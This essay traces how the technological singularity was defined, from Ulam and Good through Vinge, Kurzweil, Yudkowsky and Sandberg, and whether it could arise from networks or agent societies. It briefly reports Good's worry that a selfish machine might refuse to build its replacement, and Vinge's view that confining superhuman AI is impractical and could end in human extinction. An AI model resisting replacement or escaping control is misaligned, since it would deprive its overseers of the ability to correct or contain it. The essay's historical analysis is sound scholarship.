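# The technological singularity: how it was defined, what could start it, and whether it would be sudden

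## Where did the idea of a technological singularity come from?

The technological singularity is the hypothesis that people will create minds smarter than their own, and that those minds will then drive progress, including their own improvement, far faster than people can. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the hypothesis in the early 1980s and gave its best-known statement in a 1993 paper. He assembled it from older ideas. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had published the central argument in 1965, and the word "singularity" had appeared in print, with a looser meaning, in 1958. Earlier precursors include the marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century and John W. Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution".

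A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. "Intelligence explosion" is Good's term for a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence; writers call it hard if it takes days to months and soft if it takes years or decades. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. But the two terms have separate origins and originally meant different things.

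### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function or equation loses the regular behaviour it has nearby. The function 1/x is smooth everywhere except at x = 0, where it has no value, and its size grows without limit as x approaches 0. A function can also have a singularity without growing to infinity. The absolute value of x has one at x = 0 because its graph has a corner there and therefore no slope. An exponential curve has no singularity. For example, 2 to the power x doubles each time x increases by one, but it is finite and smooth at every x. A forecaster therefore cannot derive a date for a singularity from a record of steady doubling alone.

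In black hole physics, a singularity is the place where the collapse of matter ends. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) describes an observer who follows collapsing matter inward. Once he crosses a critical surface, the horizon, no force can hold him back. A finite time later, in the final collapse, the matter is crushed to indefinitely high density and tidal forces tear him apart. An essay from the Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science, and with them our ability to predict the future, would break down at the singularity.

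A black hole thus limits what we can know in two places, for different reasons. Outside observers cannot see events beyond the horizon because no light escapes, although the known laws of physics may still hold there. At the singularity, those laws stop working. People who apply the image to history tend to confuse these limits, but "we cannot see what comes next" is a weaker claim than "the rules we know will no longer apply".

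In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the name by referring to both mathematics and physics. From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, which is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and beyond which things are harder to know or predict than before. The objection that nothing in the real world goes to infinity therefore does not apply to Vinge's version.

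### Ulam's report of a conversation

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped to design the first electronic computers, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society, Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a friend and fellow mathematician at Los Alamos, mentioned one of von Neumann's conversations with friends, about the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form we know.

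Later writers usually credit von Neumann with the term. They may be right, but their only evidence is that single sentence, which is Ulam's summary of a conversation. The evidence is weak because Ulam did not put the sentence in quotation marks, date the conversation or say which of the two men came up with the word. He also told Robert Oppenheimer in a covering letter, Ulam (1957), that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

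The sentence does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science because "the interests of humanity may change". Von Neumann worked on a theory of automata and was very interested in the nervous system, as Ulam says elsewhere in the article, so the idea of intelligent machines was familiar to him. But his 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, *Can we survive technology*, suggests that he was worried about ordinary technology. In it he described an accelerating industrial revolution that had run up against the limits of a globe too small and too poorly organised for it.

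As mathematicians, Ulam and von Neumann would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a kind of singular point in the theory of complex functions. However close one stays to such a point, the function takes every possible value infinitely often, with at most one exception. A page later, Ulam says that von Neumann's great knowledge of history shaped his view of future events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and it fails at singular points. If Ulam was connecting the two terms, he meant that the past is a guide to the future only until extrapolation fails. He does not say this, so it is a guess based on his choice of words.

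### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker and had been writing about thinking machines since the 1950s. He supplied a mechanism, which Ulam's sentence lacks. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) contains an early form of it. Good suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. At that stage Good expected "an explosive development in science", and he explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything in the history of any science.

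Good also raised the problem that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This is an early appearance of the idea of a self-improving machine, as distinct from one that builds a successor.

In 1962 the thing that explodes is science. Three years later it is intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and then gave the argument that nearly everyone since has quoted. It takes three sentences in the original. Set out in steps, it runs:

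1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

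The definition does much of the work. Because it covers *all* intellectual activities, nobody who grants that such a machine exists can deny that it designs machines better than any person does. Step 3 needs slightly more: better than what? Presumably better than the machine itself, and there is a fair argument for that. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It is a better designer than they are. Its best design should therefore beat theirs, and theirs is the machine itself. (One can quibble that teams design machines, and that Good defined his machine as superior to any one man.)

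That produces a second machine better than the first. An explosion requires a long series of such improvements. Each new machine must be a better designer than the last, and the gains must not shrink or take longer and longer to find. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason. Most of the later debate over the intelligence explosion is about the step from 3 to 4.

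Good also made a forecast. In lines from the paper that organism.earth has collected, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". The date was wrong, but his argument does not depend on it, because he argued only that the rest would follow if such a machine existed. His remark about an unimaginable transformation comes close to Ulam's theme, but he made it in passing.

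### Vinge's column of 1983

Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview with Locus magazine, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that things would be very different very soon after an intelligence equal to a human's existed, and that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He developed the idea in a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of Omni, a popular science magazine. The column is the earliest use of the term that the dictionary records, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his first attempt at the subject in print.

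In the column he predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He used the image from physics to mean that we could not see past that point. The image merges a black hole's horizon, which stops an outsider from looking in, with its singularity, where theory fails. He did not always put the point equally strongly. A profile of him at Elon University includes a remark, quoted by the writer Kevin Kelly, that things are "completely unknowable" past the singularity, but in the 2005 talk he said only that they would be less knowable than before.

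Vernor Vinge, a novelist, based his 1983 argument on the difficulty of plotting stories set in the future. He wrote that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. This is suggestive, but it shows what writers found hard to imagine, which is only weak evidence about what will happen.

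### Vinge's NASA paper of 1993

Vinge gave the full statement of the idea ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Whole Earth Review published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), that winter.

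Vinge's trigger is broader than the machine in Good's argument. It could be any mind of greater than human intelligence, and Vinge allowed that such a mind might come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, as well as from a computer that was "awake".

From there the argument has two steps. First, progress will be much more rapid when a greater intelligence than ours drives it. Second, Vinge wrote, there seems to be no reason why that progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. That is modest wording for such a large claim, and it leaves the burden of proof with anyone who doubts it. The second step repeats Good's idea that better machines would follow, but Vinge added that the intervals between them would shrink.

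For the first step, Vinge offered a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Selection can test a variation only by letting it live or die, so "the world acts as its own simulator". People can model the world in their heads and ask what would happen if they did this or that, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. He concluded that a device running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as radical as the difference between humans and the lower animals.

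The comparison is useful for showing that the pace of change can depend on what is doing the searching, as it did when humans appeared. It is much less useful for estimating the size of the next jump. A faster mind directly shortens only the thinking involved in technical progress, and Vinge did not say what share of progress is thinking and what share is building things and waiting to see whether they work. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the event, or a day or two, he acknowledged that he had only analogies to point to.

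In the same paper, Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. This distinction shows a further gap in the argument, because the comparison with natural selection is about running simulations faster and so on its own supports only the weak kind. Yet Vinge thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering the strong kind, and the strangeness he expected, with minds that merge, copy themselves and change in size, belongs to that kind.

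Vinge credited von Neumann with Ulam's sentence and noted that he had used the word "singularity", but said he seemed to be thinking of "normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In that world, computer hardware would become very powerful and then stop improving, because nobody could automate the complicated work of designing the next generation, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. People would probably regard it as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. A great enough technological upheaval of any kind might count as a singularity by Ulam's wording, but Vinge's definition requires superhuman intelligence.

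Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. The machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, Vinge wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had addressed control in a proviso at the end of a sentence, that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought confinement impractical and listed physical human extinction among the possible outcomes.

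Vinge's own definition shifts within the paper. At one point the essence of the singularity is superhumanity, and later it is "the intellectual runaway". When he explains why the name is fair, he describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which is about prediction. These three things need not occur together. Someone might build a mind smarter than any person but find the next one too hard to build, so that no runaway followed. A runaway might also be very fast and still have results that people could foresee in outline. Vinge expected all three to arrive together, so he had little reason to say which of them the word meant.

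## How was the singularity defined in the 2000s?

In the fifteen years or so after Vinge's 1993 paper, other writers tended either to define the singularity by just one of his three meanings (superhuman minds, runaway improvement or the failure of prediction) or to return to Ulam's theme of accelerating progress. Many still cited Vinge, so readers could easily assume that these writers all meant the same event.

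### A single smarter mind

The shortest definition came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its introductory web page, which survives in a blog's copy, *What is the Singularity?* (2010), defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Besides artificial intelligence, the institute listed other possible ways to create it, including direct links between brains and computers, genetic engineering, other biological changes to the brain, and scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate a brain.

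Under this definition, the singularity is the crossing of a threshold, and speed is not part of it. The institute still concluded that thinking a million times faster than humans should be physically possible. Signals travel along the fastest human neurons at about 150 metres per second, two million times slower than light. Most neurons fire at most 200 times per second, whereas the chips of the time ran at about two billion cycles per second. A mind a million times faster would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds, and through all the time since Socrates in under 22 hours. Yet the institute thought speed "comparatively unimportant" next to better intelligence, and wrote that speeding up a whole mind does not make it smarter. By that standard, the fast humanlike mind that Vinge called weak superhumanity would not be a singularity on its own.

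The definition also doesn't require self-improvement. The institute expected a feedback loop, because technology comes from intelligence and a technology that raises intelligence should speed up its own further development. But it treated the loop as a consequence of the singularity, not as part of the definition, so one mind well beyond the human range would be enough. Someone can therefore accept the definition and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

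The weakest part of the definition is the word "smarter". The institute admitted that minds are harder to discuss than brains, and compared human brains with those of chimpanzees instead. Human brains are three times as large, with prefrontal areas six times as large, and the institute estimated that the genetic difference amounts to at most twelve million bytes. So a fairly small change in design can have enormous effects. This is a fair point about how hard smarter minds might be to build, but it does not provide a test for whether a particular machine has passed the human level, especially a machine that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

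Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, defended this narrow meaning against looser ones. In March 2002, a contributor to a mailing list wrote that the singularity approaches as technology grows and we understand less of it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Hal Finney*, answered that the singularity is "IA and AI, by definition", where IA stands for intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with tools, interfaces or biology. In his view, people who only fall further behind their own technology are not living through a singularity.

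### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, built his definition on the pace of change. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, described technological change so fast and so deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Four years later Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described a period, during which rapid change would transform human life irreversibly. Both versions rest on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Its main steps are:

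1. An evolutionary process uses the methods that it produced at one stage to create the next stage, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
3. Technology is an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution.
4. Any one method gives exponential growth only until it is exhausted. Then a new method takes over and growth continues.

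Step 4 makes the law broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but he did not think this would stop the growth of computing, because that growth had already continued through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He had plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The doubling time also shortened, from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to one.

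The evidence is much better for computing than for technology as a whole, which has no natural unit. Kurzweil used the paradigm shift, a fundamental change of technical approach, as his unit and estimated that the rate of such shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warned about this kind of estimate because people have more data on recent events, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick the events that fit, even unintentionally.

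Kurzweil derived his best-known figure from the ten-year doubling. He calculated that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can reproduce this figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate instead rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters to his argument because both totals are enormous, but both depend on the doubling continuing for a hundred years.

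Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite but look almost vertical to people who had not enhanced their own minds, so the rupture depends on the observer. In 2005 he also placed the world near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no inherent knee, because the apparent bend moves to another date when the vertical scale changes.

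So Kurzweil needed something besides the curve to date the singularity, which he put at around 2045. An archived Wikipedia article quotes his reason for not choosing an earlier year, which was that advances in computing before then do "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He defined the singularity by its pace but dated it by intelligence, which puts him closer to the Singularity Institute than his wording suggests.

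The Australian writer Damien Broderick gave a similar account and called it the Spike, a near-vertical rise in the rate of change. Eden, Moor and colleagues summarised it in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) as a future climax of technological progress.

### The Summit's event horizon

The organisers of the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, described the singularity as an "event horizon" in the predictability of technological development, beyond which present models of the future "may cease to give reliable answers". They said that either strong AI (roughly, AI with the general abilities of a person) or the enhancement of human intelligence would trigger it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quoted this description ahead of the 2009 meeting in New York.

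This definition is cautious, because a horizon that *may* make models *unreliable* is compatible with a good deal of successful forecasting. It is also hard to test, because models of technology a few decades ahead are often unreliable even without superhuman minds. Without the trigger, the definition would not distinguish the singularity from ordinary ignorance of the future.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

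In a September 2007 essay for the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas together into "Singularity paste". He divided the discussion into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

The accelerating change school, which includes Kurzweil, argues that people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, because technology builds on itself and change speeds up. This is its core claim. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

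Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that the resulting future will be stranger in kind than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

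He named Good and himself as members of the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is the feedback loop, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. People with brain-computer interfaces, for example, would probably use their better minds to design the next generation of interfaces. The school's strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggered only 0.9 others on average, one initial improvement would lead to an average of ten in all, counting itself, and the process would die out. Above 1.0, only physical limits would cap the expected total, and progress would run on the timescale of transistors rather than neurons.

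The three core claims support each other. Accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will soon improve on human intelligence, and better intelligence would speed up technology further and make the world stranger. But the claims do not imply one another. Vinge himself described a golden age that begins with rapid change, but progress eventually stops without producing superhuman minds, so the other two claims never come true.

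The strong claims conflict with one another. Yudkowsky's example was someone who extends Moore's law to make predictions about 2099. With a doubling every two years from 2007, that means 46 doublings, or roughly a seventy-trillion-fold increase. If smarter-than-human AI appears before then, extending the curve means predicting what superhuman engineers will achieve, which the strong event horizon claim says is impossible. It also means assuming that they will keep to the two-year rhythm set by human engineers, which the strong explosion claim denies. The strong explosion claim conflicts with the strong event horizon claim too, because it predicts that a rapid ascent will produce superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

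A forecaster can avoid the conflict by trusting the curve only until the first superhuman mind appears. This is sensible, but it means giving up the strong version of accelerating change for the period people most want to know about.

The division is more useful for classifying claims than people. Kurzweil, for example, asked readers to imagine a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. He wrote that they would develop, among other things, technology to make themselves even more intelligent, which would be an intelligence explosion. But he disagreed with the event horizon school, because he thought people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a page on the web forum LessWrong that explained the same three meanings, similarly observed that many versions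 of the singularity are hybrids.

### Inflection points and other meanings

Yudkowsky left out definitions that he thought contained no argument. One came from the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, includes the question "When will the Singularity occur?" Yudkowsky reported that the old Extropian FAQ put the singularity at an inflection point, the moment when technology advances most quickly and is about to slow down.

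Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connected this definition with the logistic, or S-shaped, curve. Suppose X is the amount of knowledge that people have and K is all that there is to know. Knowledge then grows at the rate

X′(t) = r(K − X)X,

where r is a constant. While X is small, growth is nearly exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K, and after that it slows, because the discoveries that remain are harder to find. The singularity is the halfway point.

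Yudkowsky asked what makes this moment interesting apart from its definition. One answer, in Sandberg's reading of the logistic model, is that the inflection point marks a historically very brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. But the model doesn't require superhuman minds, or even that the event be in the future. D. J. LePoire fitted logistic curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925. By this definition, physics has already had its singularity, which is not what Vinge or Kurzweil meant.

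In all, Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature, with some of the people who used them:

- accelerating change, at an exponential rate or faster (Kurzweil)
- technology that speeds up the development of better technology (Gary Flake)
- an intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky)
- the emergence of superintelligence (the Singularity Institute)
- a prediction horizon (Vinge)
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity (Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen)
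- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis comes (Didier Sornette)
- an inflection point (the Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis)
- progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he thought few people, if any, consider plausible

Sandberg added that a singularity might happen locally, in one entity or small group, or globally, across the whole economy, and on any timescale from that of computers to that of history. His three main groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. These closely match Yudkowsky's schools, but Sandberg credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting them in 1998.

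The last grouping combines an intelligence explosion with machines surpassing human intelligence, but the second can happen without the first. Sandberg illustrated this with a model based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's. Human intelligence stays constant at X, while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, from a very low start. The machines eventually pass X without any acceleration. People may still experience the crossing as a sudden jump, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. The crossing would be a singularity by the institute's definition, even though no explosion took place.

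What counts as evidence also depends on the definition. Kurzweil's argument draws on long records of technical and economic growth, so a lasting slowdown would count against it. Sandberg thought such records probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, since neither has to grow out of a large process already under way.

### Eden and Moor's test

In the opening chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Amnon Eden, James Moor and their two co-editors found disagreement about the singularity's causes, its timescale, and whether it was an event or a period. They also asked whether the notion was coherent at all.

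Eden and colleagues distinguished two scenarios by who becomes superintelligent. In one, software minds improve themselves in ever quicker generations. In the other, people amplify their own abilities until a posthuman race emerges. The accounts had two elements in common, which were acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human history. Eden and colleagues counted a manuscript as being about a singularity hypothesis if, and only if, it had both.

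David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the hypothesis, later adopted this scheme in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, dividing it into three parts: a quantity, its accelerated growth, and a resulting discontinuity. This is useful because authors must say what is supposed to be growing. But as a general definition it is too narrow, because it excludes the straight-line crossing in Sandberg's model, where superhuman minds arrive without acceleration. It is also too loose, because the discontinuity can last anywhere from a few hours to years, so two people can both meet the definition while disagreeing about whether anyone would have time to react.

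The table compares the main definitions. Where an author did not settle a point, the table leaves it open.

| Definition | What triggers it? | How fast is it? | Can people foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Any mind of greater than human intelligence | Much faster than human progress, at shrinking intervals | The approach, yes; beyond it, present models fail |
| Singularity Institute, in *What is the Singularity?* | Any technology that creates a smarter-than-human mind | Left open; one such mind is enough | Human ability to extrapolate breaks down |
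| Kurzweil | Compounding technological progress, leading to a merger of people and machines | Finite, but almost vertical before 2050 | Yes, including its date and the outlines of life afterwards |
| Extropian FAQ | Technological development reaching its peak rate | The fastest ever, then slower | Left open |
| Singularity Summit, 2009 | Strong AI or enhanced human intelligence | Left open | Present models may become unreliable |
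| Intelligence explosion, strong form | Improvements in intelligence that each set off more than one other | On the timescale of transistors | In outline: superintelligence, then physical limits |

### Is one of these the original definition?

Yudkowsky ended his essay by calling the event horizon thesis the original meaning of "singularity", because he attributed it to Vinge, "who coined the word". It is less clear whether Vinge defined the singularity by its unpredictability.

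Acceleration has the better claim to define the singularity if the older idea takes precedence. Eden and colleagues traced it to the American historian Henry Adams, who proposed a law of acceleration in 1904 and measured progress by how much coal a society burned. In a 1909 essay he pictured history as a curve approaching a vertical line, which his formulas placed at about 2025. Ulam's 1958 sentence is also about accelerating progress. Kurzweil cited it in support of his own view and said its first idea is that progress is exponential. But Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits many curves besides an exponential one.

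Vinge did not consistently define the singularity by its unpredictability either. He began his 1993 paper by calling the acceleration of technological progress the central feature of the twentieth century, and he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Later in the paper, he called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. In his 2005 talk, before discussing why the change should be called a singularity, he said that its exact form was unclear but that the essential development was "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans".

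The order of those two steps suggests a way to reconcile the claims. Vinge was talking about superhuman intellect, and the failure of prediction was his reason for the name. The Singularity Institute kept the same order. In its wording, preserved in a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), people create smarter-than-human intelligence, and the event gets its name by analogy with the centre of a black hole. So Yudkowsky was right about where the word came from, but the institute's definition has at least as good a claim to be Vinge's. If someone could predict a good deal about a world with superhuman minds, "singularity" would be a poor name for their arrival, but they could still arrive.

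## Could it begin in a network or in evolving programs?

Vinge's definition requires a superhuman mind but doesn't specify what it is made of, so futurists listed technical routes to one. Vinge listed four in 1993 and five in a 2008 article for *The Singularity*, a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Damien Broderick listed seven in *Tearing Toward the Spike*, an essay he wrote in 2000 and published in 2001.

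| Route | Vinge, 1993 | Vinge, 2008 | Broderick, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | The AI scenario | Growing computer power leads to human-level AI and then beyond it |
| Self-improving AI as a deliberate project | Not separate | Not separate | People set out to build it |
| Human-computer interfaces | Users so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman | Intelligence amplification | Direct augmentation of human abilities |
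| Biology | Improved natural intellect | The biomedical scenario | Genomics leads to longer lives and eventually to enhanced people |
| Networks of people and computers | Networks and their users "wake up" | The Internet scenario | The Internet amplifies the joint intelligence of individuals and small groups |
| Embedded processors | – | Digital Gaia | – |
| Uploading | – | – | Software copies of human minds |
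| Nanotechnology | – | – | Machines that assemble goods from molecules |

Broderick included nanotechnology because his Spike is a rise in the rate of change, which very cheap manufacturing could cause without any new mind. None of the lists has a separate entry for evolved programs. Artificial evolution is a way to produce an AI, so it falls under machine intelligence, but it raises its own questions because it could produce a mind that its makers do not understand.

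In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of this work one of the strongest arguments that a singularity is likely. He said hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one route or another, many without knowing it. The argument is weaker because the routes aren't independent. In 1993, Vinge wrote that every route on his list except biology depended on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware could have blocked three of the four at once.

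### Networks of people

Vinge thought researchers were underrating networks. In the 1993 paper he suggested that designers of software for group work should treat the group as a "combination organism" and invent something like rules of order for it. Such rules might keep the group focused on its task better than a meeting does, and separate members' knowledge from their egos. The Internet would do this on a far larger scale. By 2010 he had added that the human side of such a system can never exceed a few billion people, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

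Vinge later added a scenario called Digital Gaia, in which tiny networked processors, sensors and motors in nearly every object, including human bodies, together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. This scenario doesn't need people as components. In 2010 he called it a "clearcut, credible path". It is credible that people will put processors in everything, but much less clear why the processors would act as a unit, since a thermostat and a traffic light can share a network for decades without a common purpose.

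Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, tried to supply the missing mechanism. The global brain, as Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, defined it, is the collectively intelligent network formed by the people of the planet together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Nobody controls it. He described two processes that could make it more intelligent:

- **Reinforcement of links.** Suppose that many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C. The web strengthens those links, and eventually creates a direct link from A to C. Connections between brain cells similarly grow stronger with use. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for this in 1996.
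- **Stigmergy.** One person's work leaves a trace in a shared medium, and the trace prompts someone else to add to it. A reader of Wikipedia sees a mistake and corrects it, without anyone having assigned the job.

Heylighen criticised earlier versions of the idea. One held that a new level of organisation would emerge when the world's population approached ten billion, then thought to be the number of neurons in a brain. He pointed out that the accepted number had since risen to about a hundred billion, and that the comparison was too coarse anyway. He also thought it was wishful thinking for some writers to assume that more communication would somehow produce a global mind.

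Heylighen's main worry was free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Evolution has combined selfish units into larger wholes before, as when single cells formed animals, but such transitions are rare because they need controls against exploitation. Heylighen argued that close communication pushes minorities to follow a group's rules, and that groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the others. On the web, people also lose almost nothing by sharing knowledge. This is a reasonable explanation of why people write encyclopedia articles for free, but it is less convincing where interests conflict, because spam and fraud spread over the same links and a group can also enforce bad rules.

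Both processes help people find and improve what somebody already knows. A superhuman mind would also have to work out things that nobody knows, and Heylighen offered much less on that point. He conceded that Wikipedia was still far from an active and autonomous global brain. Even so, in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) expected the singularity's superhuman intelligence to be spread across all people and artifacts on the Internet, rather than centred on a single AI system.

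### Societies of agents

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, expected machines to play a larger part. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) described a future Internet in which intelligent programs would act for websites, companies, governments and individual users. The programs would bargain and exchange information so intensively that they would form something halfway between a society and a single mind. In a second stage, this mind would fuse with the people who used it. Goertzel's own company had run out of money that spring. He still bet that the first stage was no more than ten years away, but it did not arrive in that time.

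Goertzel kept the general idea in a later remark. He predicted that early AI systems with general abilities would join groups of people and narrower programs in a global brain, and that this network would reach superintelligence before any individual system did.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the general category its usual name, collective superintelligence. This is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any present cognitive system. Bostrom illustrated it with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

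Science on MegaEarth would presumably move very fast. But Bostrom noted that collective intelligence is best at problems that people can split into parts and solve separately. A million mathematicians can check a million cases in parallel. Their numbers help less when each step of a proof depends on the one before, or when one person must hold all the parts in mind.

Bostrom was sceptical that the Internet would become intelligent on its own. He thought it more plausible that many people would improve the network's software over the years until only one ingredient was missing, and that adding it would set off a rapid rise in the network's intelligence. He observed that this makes the network route converge with the AI route, because the missing ingredient is presumably an algorithm for general intelligence.

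### What would "waking up" look like?

Vinge and Goertzel both meant more than a network becoming useful, but it is hard to say what else an observer would see. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that at the 2007 Singularity Summit he asked Google's Peter Norvig whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said no. That is mild evidence at best, because neither Brooks nor Norvig had said what such a property would look like.

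Goertzel's 2001 article gives a usable criterion for when the Internet would become a mind. He argued that this would happen when the best explanation of any one part referred to the whole. His analogy was that one can explain what happens in a puddle of single-celled organisms by looking at each cell, but explaining what a cell in an animal is doing requires referring to the animal. In 2001, people could still explain websites, email viruses and shopping programs one at a time.

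An observer can check this criterion, but it is too easy to satisfy. To explain why one trader sold wheat on a given morning, an economist may have to refer to the entire wheat market, and few people think the wheat market has a mind. The criterion detects organisation, so an observer would also need evidence of general competence. For example, the network might solve problems in many unrelated fields that neither its individual members nor the teams they had deliberately organised could solve. It would be stronger evidence if the network kept pursuing a goal that no member had given it, and found substitutes when someone removed some of its parts.

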